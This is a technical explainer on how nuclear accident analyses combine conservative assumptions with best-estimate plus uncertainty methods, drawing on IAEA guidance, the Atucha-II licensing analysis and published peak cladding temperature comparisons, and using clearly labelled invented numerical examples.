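Testing every combination of ten inputs at three values each would take 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 runs. Changing one input at a time from a reference run, to each end of its range, takes only 21 runs including the reference. The IAEA warns that this kind of sensitivity study can mislead, because inputs that change together may reinforce or offset each other.

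Invented numbers for two inputs, starting power and the flow from the emergency pumps, show how the direction of an effect can flip:

| | Full pump flow | Reduced pump flow |
|---|---|---|
| Lower power | 900 °C | 1060 °C |
| Higher power | 930 °C | 1010 °C |

The analyst starts with lower power and full flow, which gives a temperature of 900 °C. Raising the power alone adds 30 °C and reducing the flow alone adds 160 °C. Both changes look worse, so the analyst combines higher power with reduced flow and gets 1010 °C. The worst case is lower power with reduced flow, at 1060 °C. This could be because the water level is lower when the pumps deliver less, so the swelling of the mixture matters more.

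Inputs can also reinforce each other. Two changes that each add 30 degrees alone might add 200 together, for instance if the core stays covered with either change but not with both. The analyst would at least find that high temperature by running the final combination. The flip is more dangerous because the final run looks like a proper worst case even though a worse one exists.

Analysts can partly fix this by repeating the sensitivity study from the final combination, moving each input back in turn. In the example, lowering the power again would raise the result from 1010 °C to 1060 °C and expose the mistake. This adds only a few runs, but it can still miss a worse case that requires two or more inputs to change together.

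### Cliff edges

In the examples so far, the temperature changes gradually with each input. At a cliff edge the change is abrupt, and the IAEA wants analysts to show that no realistically foreseeable change in an input would take the plant over one. Its 2019 guide counts the condition of equipment and the size of a hazard among these inputs, along with physical variables. The Safety Case Forum gives the example of a tsunami only slightly higher than the protective wall.

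The Forum also describes a cliff edge in an analysis of a radioactive liquid whose activity varies from batch to batch. An analyst who used the average activity might calculate a worker's dose just below the threshold for further analysis. This would underestimate the dose from the more active batches, some of which would exceed the threshold. But if the most active batches heat themselves significantly, new kinds of accident become possible that the analyst would not have considered.

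Conservative inputs protect against a cliff edge of this kind if it lies near the end of the analyst's chosen range. They offer less protection against an edge in the middle of the range, which runs at the two ends could miss, or against one just beyond it. An edge just beyond the range matters under Option 2 because of the code's errors. The cladding's reaction with steam releases heat and speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so a modest underestimate of the temperature could conceal a much larger rise. Extending the sensitivity study slightly past the permitted range can reveal such an edge. If the temperature jumps there, the margin to the criterion is misleading.

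### The confirmatory analysis

In 2009 the IAEA proposed a fairly light remedy for masking. When pessimistic assumptions might hide an important safety issue that a realistic analysis could show, it recommended running a best-estimate calculation alongside the conservative one, without evaluating the uncertainties. This extra run can show that the accident unfolds differently than in the conservative simulation, for example that the core refills later. It is much less likely to find a worst value in the middle of a range. In the three-run example, a single best-estimate run at 100% power would miss the peak at 96%.

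In 2019 the IAEA still called for sensitivity calculations for each criterion, but it also advised a confirmatory best-estimate analysis with quantified uncertainties, at least for selected scenarios whose results are particularly important. In one common form of this analysis, the analyst runs the code many times, varies the uncertain inputs together across their ranges and evaluates the results statistically. The runs then include mid-range values, as well as combinations that nobody thought to test. If some of the temperatures are higher than the Option 2 result, the analyst has reason to suspect that an Option 2 input was set on the wrong side of its range or that the conservative inputs do not compensate for the code's errors.

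The advice covers only selected scenarios, probably because the analyst has to do most of what Option 3 requires for each one. In 2003 the IAEA considered it impractical to do a complete uncertainty analysis for every accident in a safety report. The Safety Case Forum recommends openly recording each conservative or optimistic choice, which takes less work and helps with the remaining scenarios because later analysts can see which choices might cancel out.

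Even the confirmatory analysis can miss a narrow peak or a cliff edge that occurs only for a rare combination of inputs, because it uses a limited number of runs. It also normally uses the same code as the Option 2 analysis, so a phenomenon missing from the code, such as the cold layer in a pipe, will be missing from every run. Only comparison with experiments or with an independent method can reveal such an omission.

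## How are quantified uncertainties mixed with inputs fixed at unfavourable values?

Under Option 2, the conservative inputs must leave enough margin to cover the code's errors. Under Option 3, best estimate plus uncertainty, the analyst estimates how large those errors are and how much the inputs vary, then combines the two statistically. Analysts rarely have the data to do this for every quantity, so they fix some at unfavourable values. The percentile they report depends on both the statistics and the fixed values.

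### Sampling the inputs

Most methods start from the uncertain quantities that go into the calculation, an approach the IAEA called propagation of input uncertainties in 2019. These quantities include plant inputs, such as the starting power, and parameters in the code's models, such as how quickly steam carries heat away from the cladding.

The analyst first decides which quantities matter. Several experts list the physical phenomena in the accident and rank them by their effect on the result, producing what engineers call a phenomena identification and ranking table. For a large pipe break, the list would include the rate at which water escapes and the heat stored in the fuel. Each kind of accident needs its own table, because different phenomena dominate a large break, a small break and a pump trip. In 2009 the IAEA reported that analysts were increasingly ranking quantities by statistical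 methods to avoid relying completely on expert judgement.

Next the analyst gives each important quantity a range and a probability distribution within it, based on experiments, plant measurements or operating records. For example, if tests show that the code's heat transfer formula can be up to 20% too high or too low, the analyst might multiply the formula's result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If two quantities tend to rise and fall together, the analyst has to estimate how strongly they are correlated and include that correlation in the sampling.

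The analyst then runs the code many times, drawing a new random value of each sampled quantity for every run. Three of the runs might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting power, % of nominal | 99.8 | 100.5 | 100.1 |
| Heat transfer to steam, relative to the formula | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Flow through the break, relative to the formula | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
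| Emergency water | warmest permitted | warmest permitted | warmest permitted |
| Diesel generator | fails | fails | fails |
| Calculated peak, °C | 985 | 880 | 935 |

The values in the first three rows change from run to run, but the analyst has fixed those for the emergency water and the diesel generator at unfavourable values.

The analyst estimates a high percentile of the calculated peaks, usually the 95th, and compares it with the 1204 °C limit. The runs also show which quantities contributed most to the spread, and so where better data would help most. The IAEA warns that the usual techniques for this, regression and correlation, can give misleading results when an effect is not linear. For example, a straight line fitted to the results for the small break whose temperature peaked at 96% power would make power look less important than it is.

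### Extrapolating the code's errors

The analyst can also estimate uncertainty from how far the code's final results have been from measurements, without considering the individual quantities. The IAEA calls this the extrapolation of output uncertainties. *The BEPU Challenge in Current Licensing of Nuclear Reactors* (D'Auria, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2010) describes a method of this kind that researchers at the University of Pisa have developed since the late 1980s. BEPU stands for best estimate plus uncertainty.

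In the Pisa method, analysts use a computer code to simulate experiments in test facilities of several sizes, each a scaled-down reactor, and record the difference between the calculated and measured values. They check that the code reproduces the important phenomena equally well at every facility size. If it does, they assume it will do so at full size. They extrapolate the error rather than the measurements because no small facility resembles a reactor closely enough for its temperatures to apply directly to the reactor.

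In a later version of the method, the analysts store the errors in a database. They describe the state of a pressurized water reactor by six quantities, including the pressure, the amount of water in the cooling system and the core power, and by the time since the accident began. Each combination of ranges of these quantities has its own errors in value and timing. As the simulated plant passes through these states, the method applies the errors stored for each one. For example, with invented numbers, if the code calculates a cladding temperature of 900 °C at 40 seconds and the stored errors are 100 °C and 10 seconds, the real temperature could lie anywhere in a rectangle from 800 to 1000 °C and from 30 to 50 seconds. Together, the rectangles for all moments of the accident form a band around the calculated curve.

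This method needs far fewer runs of the plant model than sampling does, and no distributions for individual inputs. But it needs experiments that resemble the plant, and it does not show which quantity caused an error. The IAEA wants analysts to justify applying uncertainties from small facilities to a power plant, and to allow for measurement errors.

### What a 95/95 statement claims

In a 95/95 statement, the first 95 is the percentage of possible results that meet the criterion. The second is the analyst's confidence in that percentage, which is below 100% because the analyst can run the code only a limited number of times.

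If an analyst runs the code 20 times and reports the highest temperature, the chance that all 20 runs missed the worst 5% of possible results is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The reported temperature would then be below the true 95th percentile, and the analyst could not tell this from the runs. More runs reduce this risk.

Write *q* for the true 95th percentile of the calculated peak, and *U* for the upper estimate that the analyst obtains from a limited number of runs. A 95/95 statement requires

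$$\Pr(U \ge q) \ge 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad U \le C,$$

where *C* is the criterion. The probability in the first condition refers to the random choice of runs. If many analysts repeated the procedure with fresh random draws, at least 95% of them would obtain a *U* that was not below *q*.

In 2009 the IAEA described a probability of 95% or more as common practice, since analysts could not reach 100% with a limited number of runs. It said 95% was chosen mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice, so the number does not come from an estimate of acceptable risk. A confidence level was optional at the time. By 2019 the IAEA described both the probability and the confidence level as typical requirements for anticipated occurrences and design basis accidents, and noted that national regulations may set other levels.

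Analysts also apply 95/95 to criteria other than peak cladding temperature. For anticipated occurrences, such as a pump trip, the IAEA cites the same level for showing that no boiling crisis occurs anywhere in the core. In a boiling crisis, steam covers the cladding and the water suddenly removes much less heat.

A 95/95 statement does not show how bad the other 5% of results could be. They might exceed the limit by two degrees or by 300. In 2009 the IAEA therefore asked analysts using Option 3 to also carry out sensitivity studies, especially to look for cliff edge effects.

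### Why some quantities stay fixed

Systems availability is the clearest case of an input fixed at an unfavourable value. In 2009 the IAEA said that the licensing requirements for it should be the same whether the rest of the analysis was conservative or realistic. For design basis accidents, that meant assuming a loss of grid power as well as the worst single failure.

Analysts also fix inputs whose distribution they don't know, under a rule from 2009 that the IAEA kept in 2019. For example, if a plant's operating rules permit emergency water between 10 and 40 °C and nobody has recorded its temperature, the analyst knows the range but not the distribution. Treating every temperature in the range as equally likely would make the final percentile look more certain than the evidence allows, so the analyst uses 40 °C when checking how well the core is cooled.

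Even when data are plentiful, analysts may fix inputs to avoid combining uncertainty from gaps in knowledge with uncertainty from chance. The IAEA accepted conservative bounds as one way to do this in 2009. Sampling then covers mainly gaps in knowledge about the code's models, while the fixed values cover chance variation in the state of the plant.

Analysts usually fix the accident itself too. The IAEA advised them to use sensitivity studies to find the conditions with the smallest margin, and then to do the uncertainty analysis for those conditions. It listed unfavourable assumptions that may also apply to a realistic analysis of a loss of coolant, including the worst break location, the worst range of break sizes, the least favourable starting power and equipment out of service for maintenance. An analyst who adopted the whole list would sample little apart from the code's models. In 2019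 the IAEA was more permissive, reasoning that the inputs are very unlikely to all be at their most pessimistic values at the same time.

How much a fixed input costs depends on how the sampled ones combine. Take four independent inputs with normal distributions, and suppose that each, at its own 95th percentile, raises the peak temperature by 60 degrees. When the analyst samples all four, high values of some tend to coincide with low values of others. The 95th percentile of the result is then

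$$\sqrt{4 \times 60^2} = 120$$

degrees above the best estimate. An input that the analyst fixes at its own 95th percentile adds its full 60 degrees instead.

| Inputs fixed | Inputs sampled | Degrees above the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 120 |
| 1 | 3 | 164 |
| 2 | 2 | 205 |
| 3 | 1 | 240 |

Fixing the first input raises the reported 95th percentile by 44 degrees, and fixing the third raises it by 35. Fixing the fourth as well would not raise it further, because the 95th percentile of a single sampled input is the value at which the analyst would have fixed it. In practice, analysts often fix inputs further out, at the edge of the permitted range, so the actual increases may be larger. A plant owner with a small margin therefore has a reason to collect data on the fixed inputs, because replacing each fixed value with a distribution lowers the reported percentile without any change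 to the plant.

Correlation between inputs also changes the result. If two of the four inputs always rose and fell together, the percentile would be 147 degrees above the best estimate, but an analyst who sampled them independently would report 120 degrees.

### What the 95% is conditional on

An Option 3 result is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the real plant would stay below the limit. The 95% applies to a plant in which the fixed assumptions hold. Write *k* for a possible state of everything that the analyst has fixed, such as the generator, the water temperature and the size of the break. If *T* is the peak temperature, the probability of staying below the criterion after a pipe breaks is

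$$\Pr(T \le C) = \sum_k \Pr(k)\,\Pr(T \le C \mid k).$$

The analysis covers only the term of this sum for the state that the analyst assumed. If that state is the worst, the probability of staying below the limit is at least as high in every other state, so the overall probability is at least as high as the one reported.

The probability of exceeding the limit can be much higher when a failure is assumed than when the chance of that failure is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peak cladding temperature exceeds the limit in 5% of cases if the diesel generator fails and in 0.1% if it starts, and that the generator fails once in 100 attempts. The overall probability of exceeding the limit is then 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.15%, so the 5% overstates it by a factor of more than 30. The 0.15% also applies only once the pipe has broken, which is rare, and exceeding the limit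 does not necessarily mean that the cladding fails.

If the fixed state is not the worst one, the analysis can understate how often results exceed the limit. Suppose the analyst fixes the starting power at 102% and finds that 5% of results exceed the limit, but at 96% power the share is 12%. If the plant spends half its time near each level, the overall share is 8.5%. The analyst's 95/95 statement would be correct for 102% power but not for the plant. Sampling the power would have included both levels, if the plant's records showed them.

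The meaning of the 5% also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the sampled quantities vary by chance, such as the power on the day of the accident, then about 5 in 100 accidents of this type would exceed the limit. If the uncertainty comes from ignorance, such as not knowing the true rate of heat transfer to steam, then the same accident would exceed the limit either every time or never, because there is only one true rate. The 5% then describes how strongly the evidence supports the bad case. When analysts sample both kinds together, the percentile has neither meaning. Fixing the plant's state at a bound avoids this problem but makes the result more pessimistic.

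All of this assumes that the distributions are right and that the code includes every phenomenon that matters. Running the code more times raises confidence in the percentile of the simulated results, but it does not correct a distribution that is too narrow.

### Atucha-II

The licensing analysis for Atucha-II, a 745-megawatt reactor at Lima in Argentina, is a well-documented example of such a mixture. The German company Kraftwerk Union designed the plant, but construction stopped before it was complete. In 2006 Argentina decided to finish it without the original designer. Mazzantini, Galassi and D'Auria write in *The Role of Nuclear Thermal-Hydraulics in the Licensing of Atucha-II* that the utility, Nucleoeléctrica Argentina, asked the University of Pisa for an accident analysis independent of the designer's. All three took part in the project, as did most people who have published on it.

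A large pipe break is unusually difficult to handle at Atucha-II. Heavy water cools the fuel, and a separate, cooler body of heavy water, the moderator, slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. In an ordinary pressurized water reactor, one body of water does both jobs, so boiling it away stops the chain reaction. At Atucha-II, the coolant boils first and the moderator stays liquid. The coolant also absorbs some neutrons, so losing it makes the power rise briefly. A special system injects boron, which absorbs neutrons, to limit the rise.

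The Pisa team analysed 83 fault scenarios. D'Auria and colleagues describe the approach as combining nominal plant parameters with the failure of the most influential system. Petruzzi, Cherubini and colleagues (2015) write in *The BEPU Evaluation Model with RELAP5-3D for the Licensing of Atucha-II NPP* that the rule for the starting conditions was to choose the plant's most probable operating condition in view of the effects of the event.

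The team first ran each scenario with every system simulated, including the ordinary control systems that many conservative analyses ignore, to see what each system contributed and find the most influential one. They then selected the worst failures and ran the scenario again, and this second run was the binding one. The plant's design was so unusual that choosing the worst failure by judgement might have led them to the wrong one.

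The team treated the break in the same way, varying its size and position in sensitivity runs with two models of the plant. The highest cladding temperatures occurred for breaks next to the reactor vessel, in the pipe that returns cooled water to it. For cladding temperature, the team had to consider break sizes from 0.4 to 2 times the pipe's cross-section. The largest size represents a completely severed pipe open at both ends, and it produced the largest power surge.

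The resulting mixture is more realistic in its inputs than the IAEA list of 2009 would make it:

| | IAEA list for a loss of coolant, 2009 | Atucha-II |
|---|---|---|
| Starting power | least favourable value in normal operation | most probable operating condition |
| Equipment | worst single failure, loss of grid power | worst failure, found by preparatory runs |
| Break | worst location and sizes | worst location and sizes, found by sensitivity runs |

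The team estimated uncertainty with Pisa's own method of extrapolating errors, so in most of the analysis they did not sample inputs. They calculated one binding scenario from the most probable starting state and put a band around it, based on how far the code had been from measurements in experiments with known starting conditions. The band probably covers variation in the plant's starting power only indirectly, if at all. Sampling the power, or fixing it at the top of its range, would have covered that variation explicitly.

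Petruzzi and colleagues applied two uncertainty methods to a control rod ejection, an accident in which pressure drives a control rod out of the core and the power jumps. One was an extension of the Pisa method. The other was a method from the German safety organisation GRS, in which analysts sample the inputs. Using both on the same accident is a direct way to check how far the result depends on the method.

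The analysts' assumptions about failures varied with the frequency of the event. In one set of assumptions, all the control systems work, as do the limitation systems, which keep the plant within its operating limits. In the other, the most beneficial control system and the first signal that should shut down the reactor both fail, and the plant has to run on emergency power once the turbine trips. For the rarest accidents, which include the complete severing of a large pipe, they appear to have used only the set without these failures. That choice concerns the control and limitation systems and does not show what the analysts assumed about emergency cooling.

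The team could treat the severed pipe more leniently because it had put that accident outside the design basis. At Atucha-II, the design basis for traditional regulatory requirements is a break of 10% of the pipe's cross-section. D'Auria and colleagues acknowledge that a conservative analysis of the full break might not guarantee any remaining margin, and note that best-estimate methods are acceptable for accidents beyond the design basis. Petruzzi, Cherubini and colleagues (2016) later added that the complexity of a plant and its accidents may also justify the approach, because it makes a conservative analysis difficult.

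The rule for scarce data also applies to how quickly a pipe breaks open. A faster opening sends a larger pressure wave into the reactor. From published estimates, Mazzantini and colleagues expect a large pipe to take about 100 milliseconds to open but can't exclude shorter times. They report that licensing analyses not concerned with the pressure wave typically assume the break opens within a single time step of the code, between 1 and 10 milliseconds. Analysts have no reliable distribution for the opening time, so they in effect treat the break as almost instantaneous.

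The weakest part of the Atucha-II analysis is probably the experimental basis for its uncertainty band. No test facility reproduces this type of reactor, which has a separate moderator. The team used nine tests from five facilities built to represent other designs, adjusted the scaling to allow for the moderator, and checked individual systems of the plant separately. This is reasonable, but extrapolating errors from similar facilities is less well supported when no facility is very similar.

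D'Auria and colleagues reported wide safety margins in 2010 but gave no final figures because the team had not yet sent its results to the regulator. Argentina's regulator licensed the plant on 29 May 2014, and the reactor reached its first self-sustaining chain reaction five days later. The project had taken seven years and more than 30 scientists, an effort that is part of the comparison for a utility choosing between options.

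### How much depends on the analyst

Critics of Option 3 can point out that the analyst chooses the input ranges, which largely determine the result. The IAEA said in 2019 that the selection of uncertain inputs, their ranges and their distributions is crucial for the reliability of the results. In the example with four inputs, doubling the range of one input raises the percentile from 120 to 159 degrees above the best estimate. Two careful analysts could easily interpret the same experiments differently and choose ranges that differ by a factor of two, and both would report a 95/95 result.

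Before sampling begins, analysts make choices that matter beyond how they divide the plant into volumes. They decide which optional models in the code to switch on and which phenomena to rank as important. D'Auria and colleagues concede that the results of every uncertainty method, including their own, may depend on the method and on the person using it. They also estimate that a method may require up to several person-years of effort, which limits how often anyone will repeat an analysis independently.

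Analysts can also disagree about the physics. According to Mazzantini and colleagues, calculated and measured flow through a break can differ by as much as 30% of the measured value, despite experiments since the 1960s, and the usual procedures for validating these models appear inadequate. They also report that layers of oxide and deposits on the cladding can change its temperature by up to a couple of hundred degrees. Leaving these layers out of the ranking table could therefore omit an effect larger than the 120-degree allowance in the example.

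Defenders of the method first point to validation. The IAEA wants analysts to account for their own influence on the results before they quantify any uncertainty, and to have a validated code and a qualified uncertainty method. In 2009 it also recommended that, where possible, analysts simulate an experiment without knowing its results, so that they can't adjust the simulation to match. The Pisa team stores its errors in a database in advance partly to limit individual analysts' influence, but someone still has to choose the experiments that go into it.

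Comparison exercises test analysts by having several groups analyse the same accident with their own codes and models. Mazzantini and colleagues describe one such exercise, on a large pipe break at the Zion plant in the United States. The groups agreed reasonably well on the first peak in cladding temperature, which follows within seconds of the break, but disagreed widely about when the water would cool the cladding again.

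The agreement supports using Option 3 for the first peak, which is one of the better understood parts of the accident. The disagreement matters for the other criteria. Cladding that stays hot for longer oxidises more, so an analysis that predicts the early temperature reliably could still be wrong about whether oxidation stays within the 17% limit. The highest temperature may also come after the first peak if the core stays uncovered.

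Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than agreement with an experiment. Groups that rely on the same published formulas can make the same error, and nobody has measured a large pipe break in a full-size power reactor. In 2009, the IAEA accepted comparisons between codes as validation only if experiments or other evidence had already validated at least one of the codes.

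## How much margin does each option show?

Two analysts can calculate different peak temperatures for the same accident because they chose different options, or because they used different codes, break sizes or assumptions about equipment. Most published comparisons change several of these at once, so it is easier to start with an invented accident in which only the treatment of the code and the inputs changes.

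### An invented accident

Suppose the limit on peak cladding temperature is 1200 °C and the analyst's best estimate is 850 °C. Errors in the code and in two inputs, A and B, could make the estimate wrong. Assume that these three errors are independent, normally distributed around zero and additive, with standard deviations of 60 °C for the code, 40 °C for input A and 30 °C for input B.

The analyst also has an older, conservative code that gives results 200 degrees higher. A conservative input is set two standard deviations to the unfavourable side, which adds 80 degrees for A and 60 for B. Every calculation assumes the same equipment failure.

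Under Option 1, the analyst adds all the allowances to the best estimate:

$$850 + 200 + 80 + 60 = 1190.$$

Under Option 2, the analyst switches to the realistic code and loses the 200 degrees:

$$850 + 80 + 60 = 990.$$

Under Option 3, the analyst combines the three standard deviations by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as in the earlier example with four inputs. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the result is

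$$850 + 1.645\sqrt{60^2 + 40^2 + 30^2} = 850 + 1.645 \times 78.1 \approx 978.$$

Now suppose the analyst fixes input A at its conservative value, as analysts do when they lack data on an input, and samples only the code error and input B:

$$850 + 80 + 1.645\sqrt{60^2 + 30^2} \approx 850 + 80 + 110 = 1040.$$

Under Option 4, the analyst reports the best estimate of 850 °C.

| Calculation | Result, °C | Margin to 1200 °C | Chance that the real peak is higher than the result |
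|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1190 | 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| Input A fixed, the rest sampled | 1040 | 160 | 0.7% |
| Option 2 | 990 | 210 | 4% |
| Option 3 | 978 | 222 | 5% |
| Option 4 | 850 | 350 | 50% |

The last column follows from the combined standard deviation of 78.1 degrees. For example, the Option 2 result is 140 degrees, or 1.79 standard deviations, above the best estimate, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than that about 4% of the time. The figure for Option 1 depends on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, and real errors may not follow the distribution that far out.

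The calculation with input A fixed mixes Options 2 and 3 but gives a higher result than either. Option 2 adds nothing for the code's error. Option 3 includes that error, but it partly cancels against the errors in the inputs. The mixture includes the code's error and also adds the full 80 degrees for A. Fixing both inputs and sampling only the code's error, which is Option 2 with an explicit allowance for the code, would give an even higher result, 850 + 140 + 99 = 1089 °C.

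The Option 3 figure of 978 °C assumes an exactly known distribution of results. In practice the analyst estimates the distribution from a limited number of runs, which reduces the margin somewhat. *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies* (Mendizábal and Pelayo, 2008) describes the most widely used technique, in which analysts sort the results of random runs and use one of the highest as the upper estimate. The chance that 59 runs all miss the worst 5% of possible results is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%, so the highest of 59 results is enough for a 95/95 statement.

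In the invented accident, the highest of 59 results would on average be about 1030 °C, some 50 degrees above the true 95th percentile and 40 above the Option 2 result. An analyst who stopped at 59 runs would therefore usually report less margin under Option 3 than under Option 2. With more runs and a suitable result from the sorted list, the estimate moves closer to the true percentile of 978 °C.

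### Doubling the code's error

Suppose new experiments show that the code's error has a standard deviation of 120 degrees instead of 60. The combined standard deviation is then

$$\sqrt{120^2 + 40^2 + 30^2} = 130.$$

| Calculation | Result with a code error of 60, °C | Result with a code error of 120, °C | Chance that the real peak is higher, after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1190 | 1190 | 0.4% |
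| Input A fixed, the rest sampled | 1040 | 1133 | 1.5% |
| Option 2 | 990 | 990 | 14% |
| Option 3 | 978 | 1064 | 5% |
| Option 4 | 850 | 850 | 50% |

Option 2 still gives 990 °C, because the sum 850 + 80 + 60 does not include the code's error. The chance that the real peak is higher than 990 °C has risen from about 4% to about 14%, but the result and the limit alone do not show this. Option 1's result is also unchanged, although its 200 degrees of deliberate pessimism still cover most of the larger error.

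Whether Option 2 or Option 3 gives the higher result therefore depends on how large the code's error is. In this example they agree when the error has a standard deviation of about 69 degrees. Below that, Option 2 is more pessimistic, as the IAEA's ranking implies, and above it, Option 3 is more pessimistic.

The IAEA's condition that conservative inputs compensate for the code's uncertainties guards against this. In its 2003 report on safety margins, however, the IAEA wrote only that people "believed" the conservative inputs used in common licensing practice adequately covered errors in the code and the influence of the analyst.

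The Option 3 result reflects the larger error only if the analyst knows about it. If the error had doubled but the analyst still sampled from the old range, the result would stay at 978 °C, and the real peak would exceed it about 16% of the time, slightly more often than under Option 2. The advantage of Option 3 is that the analyst has to state the code's error as a number, which a regulator can compare with the experiments.

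### Combustion Engineering's "best-judgment" calculation

Kessler and Fader (1977) compared two calculations of a loss-of-coolant accident in System 80, a pressurized water reactor made by the US company Combustion Engineering. This is one of the earliest published comparisons for a real design. The licensing calculation used the conservative models and assumptions prescribed by Appendix K of the US emergency-cooling rules. The other, which the company called "best-judgment", used the same basic licensing programs but relaxed the conservatisms that the analysts considered most important.

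The analysts first adjusted the peak local power, the heat output at the hottest place in the fuel, until the Appendix K calculation gave a peak temperature of about 2200 °F (1204 °C), the regulatory limit. This was the highest local power at which the plant could operate. At that local power, the best-judgment calculation gave a peak temperature 980 °F (544 °C) lower, about 660 °C. Lowering the local power to a value that still allowed full-power operation, though with less flexibility, reduced the peak temperature by another 100 °F (56 °C).

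The difference between the two calculations came from several changes:

- The analysts relaxed the requirement to assume a complete severing of the pipe, and dropped a 20% addition to the standard curve for decay heat.
- They used nominal values for the containment building, which affect the pressure against which the core refills.
- They assumed that the plant lost grid power but that the diesel generators started and all active safety equipment worked at its nominal capacity.
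- They assumed that the turbine, as it slowed down, kept supplying power to the main coolant pumps while the reactor emptied.
- They calculated the flow through the break with a model the company considered appropriate.

In the IAEA's 2019 scheme, the best-judgment calculation is closest to Option 4, because the analysts assumed that the equipment worked and did not quantify uncertainty. The 544 degrees is therefore the difference between the most pessimistic option and the most realistic one, and we can infer little from it about the options in between. Part of the difference comes from relaxing the assumptions about the break, so the two calculations may not describe the same accident.

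Kessler and Fader concluded that Appendix K predictions were "extremely conservative", but acknowledged that they had not tried to attach a confidence level to their result. The company also had a commercial interest in showing that its licensing results were pessimistic. A best-judgment calculation would need some of the 544 degrees to cover its uncertainty. In the invented accident, Options 1 and 4 are 340 degrees apart, but the difference falls to 212 degrees when the analyst uses the 95th percentile instead of the best estimate.

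The example also shows why a small margin in a licence application may reveal little about the plant. The analysts had raised the local power until the licensing result reached the limit. With a less pessimistic method, they could have raised the power further and still reported a result at the limit.

### Other published comparisons

Later comparisons mostly found smaller differences, partly because the analysts relaxed fewer assumptions.

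| What the analysts changed | Fall in the calculated peak, degrees |
|---|---|
| The formula for the reaction of cladding with steam | 35 |
| One licensing sequence replaced by a range of sequences with probabilities | 38 to 43 |
| Plant conditions sampled, conservative models kept | 80 to 100 |
| Quantities related to emergency cooling sampled in a best-estimate code | 91 |
| Realistic models and inputs, with quantified uncertainty | can exceed 200 |
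| Most major conservatisms relaxed, no quantified uncertainty (System 80) | 544 |

The smallest figure comes from Rohatgi, Saha and Chexal, in *Considerations for Realistic ECCS Evaluation Methodology for LWRs*. They report that replacing the Baker-Just formula for the metal's reaction with steam by the more realistic Cathcart-Pawel formula lowered the peak temperature in a licensing calculation by 63 °F (35 °C), with everything else unchanged. They note that the reduction is smaller at lower temperatures, because the reaction becomes significant only above about 1600 °F (871 °C).

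The value of a realistic formula therefore depends on when the analyst introduces it. An analyst who changes the formula first, starting from a licensing result near 1204 °C, gains about 35 degrees, but one who changes it after relaxing everything else, near 660 °C as in the System 80 calculation, gains almost nothing. An analyst therefore cannot divide the 544 degrees into fixed shares for each assumption. The invented accident does not show this effect, because its allowances simply add up. Near the real limit, a pessimistic code and pessimistic inputs reinforce each other, because each makes the cladding hotter and so makes the reaction release more heat.

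Pessimistic assumptions can also change when in the accident the cladding gets hottest. In the best-estimate calculations that Rohatgi and colleagues reviewed, this happened while the reactor was emptying. The licensing rules required analysts to assume that only one set of emergency pumps worked and that the main coolant pumps lost power. These assumptions delay the return of water and raise the temperature in the later phase, when the core refills. Two analyses of the same pipe break may therefore report peak temperatures from different phases, and the difference between those peaks does not measure either analysis's error in a particular phase.

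A method from Taiwan combines a conservative code with realistic inputs, a pairing that the IAEA's table omits. Liang, Chou and colleagues (2011), in *Development and application of a deterministic-realistic hybrid methodology for LOCA licensing analysis*, observe that a realistic analysis with quantified uncertainty can show over 200 degrees more margin than Appendix K. In their hybrid, analysts keep the Appendix K models, so they don't have to quantify the errors of each physical model, and sample only the state of the plant. This recovers about 80 to 100 degrees of that margin.

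In the invented accident, the two inputs together have a standard deviation of 50 degrees, so the same hybrid would give 850 + 200 + 1.645 × 50, or about 1132 °C. That is 58 degrees below Option 1 and far above Option 2. Most of the pessimism in the example comes from the code, so replacing the code recovers more margin than sampling the inputs. The inputs could matter more in a plant whose operating limits are far from its usual conditions.

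Another way to gain margin is to put the Appendix K models into an advanced code such as RELAP5, as Liang, Chang and Hung (2002) describe. They accept that a best-estimate method gives the greatest margin, but say it generally takes much more work to develop. An Appendix K analysis in an advanced code is still Option 1 because its models remain deliberately pessimistic, so two Option 1 analyses of the same accident can show different margins.

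The safety report for Maanshan, a plant in Taiwan, gives a peak temperature of 1383.7 K (1111 °C) for a large pipe break. Analysts who modelled the break with the code RELAP5/MOD3.3, and varied quantities related to emergency cooling over ranges taken mainly from the plant's documents, found a highest peak of 1293 K (1020 °C). The 91-degree difference probably reflects more than the choice of option, because the analysts also built a new model of the plant. Since they sampled quantities related to emergency cooling, their result also appears to leave out most of the code's own errors, and in this respect it resembles Option 2.

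*Risk informed analysis of the large break loss of coolant accident* (Liang et al., 2016) also uses Maanshan to test the 2009 version of Option 4, which uses probabilities for equipment failures. It calculates peak temperatures for 14 accident sequences that mattered most in the plant's probabilistic analysis. The gain in margin over the traditional method was only about 38 to 43 degrees, even though the traditional licensing sequence was about 90 times less likely than the sequence that determined the risk-informed result. A very unlikely sequence is therefore not necessarily much hotter than a more likely one.

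A realistic analysis can also leave little margin. As part of an international comparison, GRS used its code ATHLET to analyse a complete break of a cold-leg pipe, which carries cooled water back to the reactor, at the Zion plant. The 95/95 upper limit for the cladding temperature was 1155 °C while the reactor was emptying and 1129 °C while the core was refilling. The higher value is only 45 °C below a 1200 °C limit, a much smaller margin than the System 80 figures might suggest. However, the Zion and System 80 analyses differ in plant, code and assumptions, and the 660 °C for System 80 includes no allowance for uncertainty.

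None of these comparisons is between Option 2 and Option 3 for the same plant and accident with everything else equal. There is fairly strong evidence that realistic models remove a great deal of pessimism. But the claim that sampling the inputs shows more margin than fixing them, once the analyst counts the code's errors, depends here on the arithmetic of the invented accident and on assumptions about how errors combine.

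Results within Option 3 can depend significantly on the analyst's choices. Five European groups calculated the uncertainty for the same experiment, a small break in the Japanese Large Scale Test Facility, a scaled-down reactor. According to the IAEA's 2003 report, three groups assigned probability distributions to the inputs by judgement, one used bounding ranges, and the University of Pisa extrapolated errors from earlier experiments. Their temperature ranges differed significantly. For the four methods based on inputs, this was mainly because the groups set wider or narrower input ranges and treated different inputs as uncertain.

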